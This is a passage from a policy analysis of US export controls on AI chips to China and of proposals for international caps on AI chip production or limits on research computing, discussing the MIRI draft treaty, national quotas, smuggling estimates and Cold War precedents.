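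On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, was not one of them, and the State Department did not invite China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

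The signatories declared that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure was "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no list of controlled goods, no limit on chip production, no inspections and no penalty for a country that ignores it. The five proposed groups cover pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, investment hubs and security. Most of this work would raise chip production if it succeeded.

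Signing did not exempt a country from US controls. One day after Singapore signed, BIS released the November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips sent there unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

The declaration refers only to "hostile actors", and a person familiar with it told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the text does not single out China (*Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*). But its timing, three days before Trump met Xi, would be hard to explain without reference to China.

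### How much computing power China has lost

Before the controls of October 2023 took effect, Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected countries had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had gone on to acquire 20 per cent of the world's AI chips, it would own about 4 million of the 20.2 million in the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It actually owns 1.12 million by that count. The difference of nearly 3 million is a rough upper estimate of how many chips the controls have kept from China, because American cloud companies have increased their spending so quickly that China's share would probably have fallen anyway, and because Beijing has turned down some chips it could have bought.

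Two forecasts also show a large gap. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington policy group, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on which kind of arithmetic developers use. That month Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on the export controls in the Biden administration, estimated that Huawei's total AI computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Both forecasters wanted to keep the controls, though McGuire's figure for 2025 is close to the 5 per cent that Chinese production targets imply.

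H200 sales to China have stayed far below what they would have been without restrictions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Beijing reduced sales further by being slow to approve even the capped purchases it allowed, and Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times. The newspaper also reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026.

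#### Smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Their range was wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, because they had to rely on scattered evidence such as press reports of individual operations.

Black-market sales suggest a similar scale. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Dealers' asking price for a server with eight B200s was about $490,000, roughly 50% more than the American price. If all the money went on such servers, it bought about 16,000 chips. Counting each chip as 2.5 H100s, sales at that rate would come to around 160,000 H100-equivalents a year.

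American prosecutors have found only a fraction of this trade. In December 2025 they announced they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Chipmaking machines have also reached China illegally. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, a large American maker of these machines, would pay $252 million for illegal exports.

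Smuggling makes a big difference to China but a small one to the worldwide balance. Analysts thought Nvidia would sell China about a million H20s in 2024:

| Source of chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 140,000 | about 140,000 |
| Legal H20 sales, 2024 | about 1 million | about 150,000 |
| Huawei's Ascend chips, 2025 (US official's maximum) | 200,000 | about 160,000 |

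The H20's figure understates its usefulness, because its memory is faster than the H100's, so it runs trained models better than its processing speed suggests. By these figures, smuggling supplied nearly as much computing power in a year as Huawei did. But all three sources together come to about 450,000 H100-equivalents, while designers outside China were selling 18 million a year at the end of 2025.

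### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia has long argued that controls hurt the United States more than China. When the Biden administration announced its quota system in January 2025, the company said the rules would "do nothing to enhance US security" and risked squandering America's lead, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Critics expect that Chinese customers who can't buy American products will buy Chinese ones instead, and that the revenue will help Chinese suppliers improve.

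Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and found few replacements elsewhere. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value. The study also found signs that China responded by innovating more and buying more from non-American firms. However, most of its data predate the AI chip controls.

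Chinese toolmakers have gained. Revenue at Naura, the largest, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. In late 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. A fab that could freely buy American tools would have little reason to try unproven local ones.

But China's effort to build its own chip industry began well before the first AI chip controls in October 2022. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in July 2022. Faster growth among toolmakers also does not mean more AI chips, because SMIC still lacks EUV machines and Huawei still has to replace foreign HBM. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

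The controls have probably made China try harder to make its own chips but produce fewer of them. That balance could change if Chinese engineers get a domestic EUV machine into volume production, because China would have had much less reason to build one if it had kept buying from ASML.

### Beijing's answer

Beijing's main tool is its dominance in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. China mines about 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refines about 90 per cent. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago.

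Beijing has since used the same tool against a chip control. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This "affiliates rule" could have covered thousands of subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. China responded the next month with the rare-earth rules that applied to goods made abroad, and both governments then suspended their measures under the trade truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

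China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November 2026 rule and promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead. It had announced none by the time the two presidents met that week. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's paraphrase (2026).

The MATCH Act, which the US Senate has included in its annual defence bill, could provoke a stronger reaction. It would push Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more chipmaking machines, including the older ASML models that SMIC depends on. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese officials would see any new controls as breaking the truce and would respond with wider controls on rare earths.

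Rare earths give China leverage only until other countries open enough mines and refineries, just as chip controls give the United States leverage only until China can make the chips itself. When either country uses its leverage, it weakens its own position by giving the other a reason to pay for substitutes.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which had 17 members by the end. CoCom had no treaty, but unlike Pax Silica, it had agreed lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods and a rule that any member could block an exception.

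CoCom probably slowed Soviet computing, though Soviet planning also held it back considerably. From the early 1970s the Soviet bloc built a family of computers modelled on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Soviet agencies also got Western technology through spies and front companies. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold precision milling machines fitted with Norwegian controllers to the Soviet navy's suppliers between 1982 and 1984, and American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines.

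The members often disagreed about how strict to be. Britain abandoned the tighter rules on trade with China in 1957. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to honour their contracts, and the administration gave up after five months. European governments are no keener on American chip policy. In early 2025 Hmaidi and Chang wrote that Western allies wanted to limit China's military build-up, but that few accepted Washington's claim to dominance in AI.

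CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over each other's sales. Russia is a member and can block changes to the arrangement's control list. Partly for these reasons, the United States now relies on its own rules and on deals with a few governments.

### Whether controls lower world output

Someone who wants fewer AI chips in the world may hope that keeping them from China is a start. Whether it is depends on whether buyers elsewhere want the chips. Let $K$ be the number of AI chips that plants outside China can make in a year, $D$ the number that buyers outside China want, and $C$ the number that Chinese buyers want from those plants. Then

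$$\text{output without controls} = \min(K,\ D + C)$$

$$\text{output with controls} = \min(K,\ D)$$

If $D$ is at least as large as $K$, the plants make the same number of chips with or without controls, and controls only change who gets the chips. Suppose $K$ is 18 million and $C$ is 4 million. If $D$ is 20 million, the plants make 18 million chips either way. If $D$ falls to 15 million, they make 18 million without controls and 15 million with them.

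The first case describes the market since 2025, because packaging and memory have been so scarce that other buyers have taken whatever China could not. US designers bought much of the HBM that Chinese companies stopped buying after December 2024. Beijing capped purchases of Nvidia's H200, yet the company's revenue in the three months to October 2026 was about twice that of a year earlier. American officials also assume that capacity is scarce. The January rule on the H200 requires exporters to show that sales to China won't use foundry capacity that American customers need, which would be pointless if TSMC had capacity to spare.

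CoCom worked in a different market, where American computer makers had the capacity to fill the orders they lost to export controls. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. More than half of this was lost sales to other Western countries, whose companies preferred suppliers without American paperwork. If demand for AI falls and leaves chip plants idle, today's controls could start to reduce output too.

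Controls on machines are more likely to have reduced total capacity already. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never received it. With EUV, it might now be able to make far more than 20,000 wafers a month suitable for AI chips. World output of AI chips would have risen by less than this extra capacity suggests, because memory was the tighter limit in 2025. And if the controls lead China to build a complete supply chain it would not otherwise have built, the world could eventually have more capacity than under free trade.

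For people who fear powerful AI no matter who builds it, moving chips from Chinese to American buyers could make things worse. It slows China, which is in second place, but may speed up the American companies that are building the most advanced systems.

### Whether controls are something to trade

Controls could still help bring about a later agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. It has already relaxed controls twice in deals with China. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included H20 sales in its deal with China over magnets. That November, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year after trade talks (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In both cases each country eased a recent restriction of its own, but neither accepted a limit on AI.

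China also seems to want American chips less than it did. Chinese officials regularly asked the Biden administration to remove the controls, including at the Geneva talks in 2024. But controls did not come up in the two countries' talks on AI safety before the September 2026 summit, according to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who attended. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips. But Greer had excluded national security controls from the trade talks, so Beijing may have seen no point in asking.

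An offer to lift controls would have to be believable as well as attractive. In 2025, the United States banned H20 sales to China, then allowed them again within about three months. The administration is now split over how strict to be, and the Treasury secretary has publicly complained about the Commerce Department's delays. Congress could also pass a law restoring controls that a president had lifted. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for a concession that Washington could not easily reverse.

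Export controls do not destroy all trust between rivals. In September 2026, after four years of controls, the United States and China agreed to set up a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, although it was not yet working by mid-November. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise limited their missiles in 1972 and banned a class of them in 1987, while CoCom kept Western computers from Moscow. But those treaties covered weapons that both countries could make for themselves. An agreement on AI chips would limit the same product that the United States is withholding from China, so Beijing could see it as a promise to stay behind.

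CoCom also shows that controls can be relaxed for political reasons. In 1985, when China was a useful partner against the Soviet Union, its members agreed to speed up approval of many exports to China. A similar offer would be awkward in a deal to limit chip production, because China would gain most from EUV machines and the equipment to make HBM, which would let it build the capacity the deal was supposed to restrain. Washington could instead offer finished chips, which would add no factories, but Beijing's caps on the H200 suggest that it would not give up much for them.

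## The case for an agreed limit on production

Supporters of an agreed limit believe that the danger from AI grows with the number of chips in the world, whoever owns them. They want the states that control the supply chain to decide together how many AI chips to allow factories to make. Few people have worked out this position in detail. The fullest version is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI's staff think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity.

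### The argument

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI chips are physical objects that officials can count.
2. A few plants make nearly all of them, and nobody could replace those plants quickly or secretly.
3. No state can hold down world output by itself.
4. The states that control the hardest steps therefore have to set a limit together.
5. They should do it soon, because every year brings more chips, more plants and more governments whose consent they need.

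The argument also assumes that fewer chips would make the world safer, which people who would rather limit the use of chips dispute.

Counting is possible because AI chips look different from other chips. Inspectors could recognise them by their large stacks of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices, according to the MIRI draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). However, checking for HBM would miss some AI chips. Cerebras and Groq, two American designers, have built AI chips that keep their data on the logic silicon and need no HBM. If a limit applied only to chips with HBM, other designers would have a reason to do the same.

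There is strong evidence that few plants make AI chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a related treaty with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the treaty's notes, two or three plants support TSMC's 5 nm node. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had noticed the same pattern by about 2012 in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on whether governments could delay computer simulations of whole human brains by regulating chip plants. At the time, about 20 companies could make chips at the old 130 nm node, but only five could at 20–22 nm. Today three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) make logic chips in volume at 5 nm or below.

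Branwen also collected evidence that small losses of production can have large effects. In December 2010 the power at a Toshiba memory fab dipped for less than a tenth of a second, and world output of flash memory for the quarter fell by 7.5 per cent. In 2011 floods in Thailand hit factories that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. The price of storage, which had been halving every year, roughly doubled, and by 2017 the industry still had not returned to its old rate of progress. Mergers that left just three hard-drive makers also contributed. Even so, the episode suggests that a limit on chips could slow the fall in their price for years.

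Several states could each cut output alone for a while, but none could keep it down, and any state that tried would bear most of the cost. Taiwan, for example, could stop most of the world's supply of frontier AI chips for years, but it would lose the income while other countries built replacements.

Limiting chip production without China would also be less risky than limiting AI models without it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese chip production is much further behind. If Huawei and Cambricon met their 2026 targets and then doubled their output every year, they would need more than four years to reach the 18 million H100-equivalents a year that designers outside China were selling at the end of 2025. The United States and its partners could therefore limit their own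 production first, while they negotiated with Beijing.

#### Whether sooner is easier

As new fabs open abroad, a limit would need the consent of more governments, but inspectors would have few additional companies to deal with, because TSMC owns the fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto. China is the main exception, since it plans for several more companies to produce chips.

The growth of output is a better reason to hurry. Designers have been selling about 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. At that rate, delaying a freeze by a year would set the limit on annual production 2.5 times higher. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability by two-thirds each year, so even a fixed number of chips becomes more dangerous over time.

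Waiting also has advantages. Public support could grow, perhaps after a serious accident, and engineers need an estimated two to five years to develop good monitoring devices for the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, so MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) describes a path in stages. The United States and China would first track their own hardware and share limited information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. This path is probably more realistic than a sudden treaty, but its early stages would not stop production from growing, so it gives up much of the benefit of acting early.

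### What Article VI would do

The draft treaty would mainly limit training. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and would put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Article VI, on chip production, is meant to keep new chips within this system.

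Monitoring would begin in the fab. Inspectors would follow the logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, then follow the finished chips through sale and shipping until they were installed in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues would also monitor important inputs such as EUV machines.

If the technical body could not monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. This would be hard for China, whose chipmakers disclose little about their advanced production. Beijing would have to let inspectors into the chipmakers' plants or stop making AI chips there.

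The trade rules are strictest for the machines that make AI chips:

| Product | Trade within and between member states | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally allowed, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | Free | Only with permission |

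Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly because factories outlast chips. They particularly fear that a state could join the treaty, import machines, build its own chip industry and then leave.

The rule on machines would let Washington and Beijing veto each other's growth in chip production. China could block a new machine for a TSMC packaging line that makes AI chips, and the United States could block one for SMIC, even one built by a Chinese company, because the rule also covers sales inside a member state. The effect on production would depend on which machines counted. EUV machines, which also print phone processors, could fall under the strict rule or the looser one. Scher and colleagues leave most of the definitions to an unwritten annex.

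Paragraph 7 of the article would allow the Executive Council to cap how many AI chips the world makes in a year. The cap should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, but prevent any state from building up enough capacity to develop superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement.

However, the Council would not have to set a limit, and either the United States or China could veto one. A single no vote would block a purchase of machines. If the two governments disagreed, the rule on machines would therefore restrain production, but paragraph 7 would not.

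Another article would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make it harder for designers to get around a cap on the number of chips.

#### How tight the limit would be

Scher and colleagues give no figure for paragraph 7, but their description allows a rough calculation. Let $S$ be the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, $L$ the number of years a chip stays in service and $g$ the growth in the stock that the Council permits each year. The annual limit is then

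$$C = S\left(\frac{1}{L} + g\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is for replacing old chips and the second is for expansion. The table assumes that chips last five years and that "modest expansion" means 5 per cent a year. It also assumes a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with sales then continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year until the limit begins. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

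| Limit begins at the end of | Stock | Annual output just before | Annual output under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| 2026 | about 50 | 45 | about 12 |
| 2027 | about 123 | 112 | about 31 |

"Modest expansion" would mean cutting output by nearly three-quarters, no matter when the limit began, because most AI chips are new and few need replacing. If the Council allowed only replacements for worn-out chips, factories could make almost nothing at first, since about five-sixths of the stock would be less than two years old.

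Based on the table's figures, each year of delay would raise the permitted output about 2.5-fold, even if the rule stayed the same.

### Monitored production or a ban

Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips and destroying existing ones. They prefer to let monitored plants keep making them, mainly because they regard many uses of AI chips as safe, such as running existing models. Even a ban would need inspectors to check that the plants were making only other kinds of chips.

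Monitored production also gives countries a reason to join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty text published with the book, would allow only members to own AI chips or the means to make them. A ban would remove that incentive.

A ban on production becomes more attractive if monitoring is likely to fail. Scher and colleagues name it as the alternative if inspectors could not track production and prevent smuggling. A ban would take effect gradually, with AI services shrinking each year as existing chips wore out.

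The main argument for going further than monitoring is that it would lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to build dangerous AI after leaving or breaking the agreement. If governments scrapped both AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more, because a state would first have to rebuild the industry. But they trust monitoring enough to doubt that the extra time is worth losing all AI chips.

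A production cap alone might add much less time, because the world already has so many chips. Suppose a state controls half of them when it leaves the agreement. At the end of 2025, half the world's total was 10 million H100-equivalents. These could perform $10^{28}$ FLOP in 12 days if each ran at half of an H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume. The next table compares that stock with the roughly 60 million that would be half the total two years later if production kept growing.

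| Computation needed for dangerous AI | With 10 million H100-equivalents | With 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{28}$ FLOP | 12 days | 2 days |
| $10^{29}$ FLOP | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| $10^{30}$ FLOP | 3.2 years | 6 months |

The real times would be longer, because nobody can make so many chips work together perfectly. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. If it needed $10^{28}$ FLOP, two years of restraint would add only ten days, too little time for other governments to do much. If it needed $10^{30}$, the same restraint would add more than two and a half years. A cap is therefore most useful if superintelligence needs a very large amount of computation to train.

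#### Dismantling the supply chain

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants governments to make an international commitment to dismantle the supply chain for AI computing by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He fears that governments will otherwise have to choose between letting dangerous AI spread and watching everyone closely enough to stop it. He thinks removing the hardware would avoid most of that surveillance, although governments might still have to monitor people who know how to rebuild the industry. He would compensate companies for their factories and pay owners to hand in their chips.

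Buying the chips would be expensive but possible. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $625 billion, somewhat less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. If the stock reached 50 million by the end of 2026, it would cost over $1.5 trillion. Used chips should be cheaper, but these figures exclude the factories and the fall in the value of companies like Nvidia.

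Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. It would be hard to keep their losses that small if governments closed whole fabs, because fabs mostly make non-AI chips. Closing only HBM plants and CoWoS packaging lines would spare most other products. But TSMC could make AI chips again as soon as someone rebuilt those lines, so breakout would take much less than a decade.

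If governments monitored production, they could tighten the limits later. If they destroyed the industry and the danger turned out to be small, rebuilding it would take years and hundreds of billions of dollars. However, a state that left a monitored system would still have its chips and factories. The choice therefore depends on how far governments trust inspectors to notice cheating, and on whether they could respond within the weeks or months that the state's existing chips might leave them.

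### National quotas

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. A ceiling on chip production is one of its about 11 mechanisms. Governments would first agree which chips count as high-performance, using measures such as memory bandwidth. Each country or bloc would then divide a national quota among its manufacturers, and an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers would coordinate the totals.

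A manufacturer would need a licence to make more than a set number of chips. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, it could lose the licence, pay a fine or lose access to design software and lithography machines. Losing access to the machines would be the most serious penalty for a company whose own government was unwilling to punish it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues take the idea from two existing systems. The US Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much of certain drugs companies may make each year, based on expected legitimate need. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, sets production targets for its members, who benefit from the higher price but often pump more than they promised.

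The drug model has stronger enforcement, but "legitimate need" is hard to define for AI chips. If governments counted every chip that a law-abiding company wanted to buy, the quota would rise with demand and would not limit production. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also adjust quotas for risk and existing stockpiles, but do not give a formula. It would be easier to persuade chipmakers to accept the OPEC model, and they could also gain from higher prices.

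Proponents of a limit also cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less. Chipmakers could receive similar payments. Halving AI chip output from its 2025 level would mean paying memory makers alone about $16 billion a year.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of governments that would set quotas. China is not on the list. Quotas for these five could work for several years without China, but the members would become less willing to limit their own production as Chinese output grew.

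### Proposals that limit something else

Several well-known proposals sound like limits on chip production but would not restrict it. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes limiting the computation that goes into a single AI system, but factories could still make as many chips as they liked.

PauseAI (2024) wants a summit to produce a treaty that every UN member would sign. The treaty would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI considers hardware limits only as a long-term policy, for when someone might train superintelligent AI on consumer machines. Even then, it would limit improvements in lithography and chip design rather than the number of chips.

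| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | What would end or change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, new chipmaking machines and, optionally, annual chip output | The United States and China, unanimously | A long record of solving safety problems, plus controls on misuse; a member may leave with 12 months' notice |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Annual output of high-performance chips | National governments, coordinated by an agreement or producers' alliance | Changes in risk, demand, politics or stockpiles |
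| Krueger | The existence of advanced AI chips and the factories for them | Governments, through an international commitment | No end planned |
| *Slowing Moore's Law* | Progress in chipmaking, through regulation of fabs | A powerful state or group of states | Not specified; Branwen tests only whether it could work |
| PauseAI | Training beyond GPT-4; later perhaps improvements in hardware | UN members and a new international agency | Proof of safety and democratic control, which may never come |
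| Miotti | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Member states and a new international agency | Compelling evidence that the agency could build advanced AI safely |

Even people who want binding international controls on AI rarely propose limiting chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 review of eight detailed proposals found production caps in only two, those of Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues. Only Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would definitely create a cap, because the relevant paragraph in Scher and colleagues' proposal, paragraph 7, is optional. The two proposals are also not independent, since Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI.

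The other six proposals mostly try to find out where chips are and what their owners do with them:

| Measure | How many of the other six include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 6 |
| Inspectors at data centres | 5 |
| Satellite surveillance | 5 |
| Tracking of newly made chips | 4 |
| Reports on the use of computing power | 4 |
| Inspections of chip fabs | 3 |
| Official approval before large training runs | 3 |
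| Switches that can disable chips | 3 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 1 |
| Cap on chip production | 0 |

This preference makes sense if monitoring works, because the total number of chips matters less once inspectors know where every chip is and can stop its misuse. A cap would help limit the harm if inspectors miss something or a state withdraws from the agreement. But it has a serious drawback, which is that it also takes chips away from people who would have used them safely.

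### Whether any government wants a cap

No government or serving official appears to have called for a cap on the production of AI chips. Branwen considered Chinese support unlikely even in 2012, because Chinese leaders valued economic growth so highly and distrusted international agreements.

The American politicians who come closest to proposing a limit on chip production want to restrict AI development instead. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat from Arizona, where TSMC has its American fabs, urged President Trump in a letter to lead an international effort on AI rules, as Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. Representative Greg Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" and a pause on the most advanced systems, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* (2026).

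Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would stop companies from training or modifying systems above $10^{25}$ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The restrictions apply to AI developers, so chipmakers could keep expanding during the pause.

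In August 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed a rolling technical threshold for AI chips sold to China. The Commerce Department would base it on a yearly assessment of what Chinese factories could make themselves. The proposal would not limit how many chips companies could sell to other buyers.

The data-centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could reduce production more, although they did not present it as a production cap. Their bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. Few countries would qualify today. If the ban also covered chips that TSMC ships directly from Taiwan to other countries, chipmakers would eventually lose many buyers in the United States and abroad and would probably have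 to make fewer chips.

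## The case for limiting how chips are used instead

Most of the work AI chips do is harmless. Supporters of use limits want governments to leave chip factories alone and restrict only the dangerous part, such as very large training runs, the computing AI companies use for research, or the sale of the most capable systems.

Limiting how chips are used also requires action from different governments than limiting their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Congress could therefore regulate most of the world's AI computing without the agreement of Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. The law would have to apply to American companies abroad as well, because otherwise they could move their largest training runs to another country.

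### What a production cap would take away

A production cap limits the supply of chips before anyone knows whether a buyer will use them to train a dangerous system or to search for new medicines. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes a similar objection to taxes on computing. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that companies already use AI for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that more expensive computing would slow all of this work. A production cap would slow it too.

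Scientists have quickly come to rely on AI. In April 2026, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI. By August, 25 per cent did, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In biology, 17 per cent of preprints acknowledge using language models. These figures don't measure how much slower researchers would work without the tools.

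A cap on chip manufacture would probably cut off smaller users before the large AI developers it is aimed at. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips became scarce, these five developers could outbid most universities, hospitals and small firms. They could expand 2.6-fold without any new chips if they took over everyone else's computing. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause.

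Governments could protect hospitals and universities by reserving chips for them, but this would itself be a limit on use, because officials would decide who may use chips and for what.

### A cap on research computing

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay published online in 2026, sets out a use limit in some detail. It takes no position on whether governments should slow AI now, and asks which tools would work best if they decided to. It recommends three restrictions on AI companies:

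1. a ceiling on the computing each company may spend on research and development in a year;
2. a tax on research computing below that ceiling, with a rate that rises with the amount used and no charge for small companies;
3. a separate ceiling on any single training run.

The essay focuses on research because companies find better algorithms there. The final training run of a new model takes about a tenth of a company's research computing, though this estimate comes mainly from one company in one year. A limit on training runs alone would leave the other nine-tenths free for experiments that make each permitted run more productive. The third restriction is still necessary because a company could otherwise put its whole yearly allowance into one run about ten times the usual size.

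The ceilings are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly once AI passes some level of ability, such as a system that nobody can control. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually, and it lets a company go ahead with research it values enough to pay for. Regulators could also raise the ceiling for a company that made a convincing case that it could manage the risks of faster progress, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research.

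A cap on research computing would cover a fairly small part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If the other four large developers did the same, research at the five companies used about 3 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of those in operation.

For unemployment, the essay instead recommends a tax on AI use that rises with a system's capability. A flat tax on each token, the small unit of text a language model processes, would also fall on weaker systems that mostly help people do their jobs. But regulators would find it hard to rank systems by capability, and customers could avoid a high tax by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

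Some economists argue against taxing computing. The blog post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* starts from the standard rule that a tax on an activity should equal the harm it does to other people. Computing may instead benefit other people, for example because the industry learns to make chips more cheaply as it makes more of them, so the right policy could be a subsidy. This argument is weaker against a tax on only the largest companies' research, where the possible harm is much greater.

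Evasion is a more serious problem for the proposal. A company could record research as customer service or split itself into several smaller companies. Some work, such as using one model to write training material for another, is hard to classify even for an honest company. A regulator could check a company's declared research by subtracting customer use from the total capacity of its chips, but the company would supply the figure for customer use too. A ceiling for each company would also hold back only the leaders, while smaller rivals caught up.

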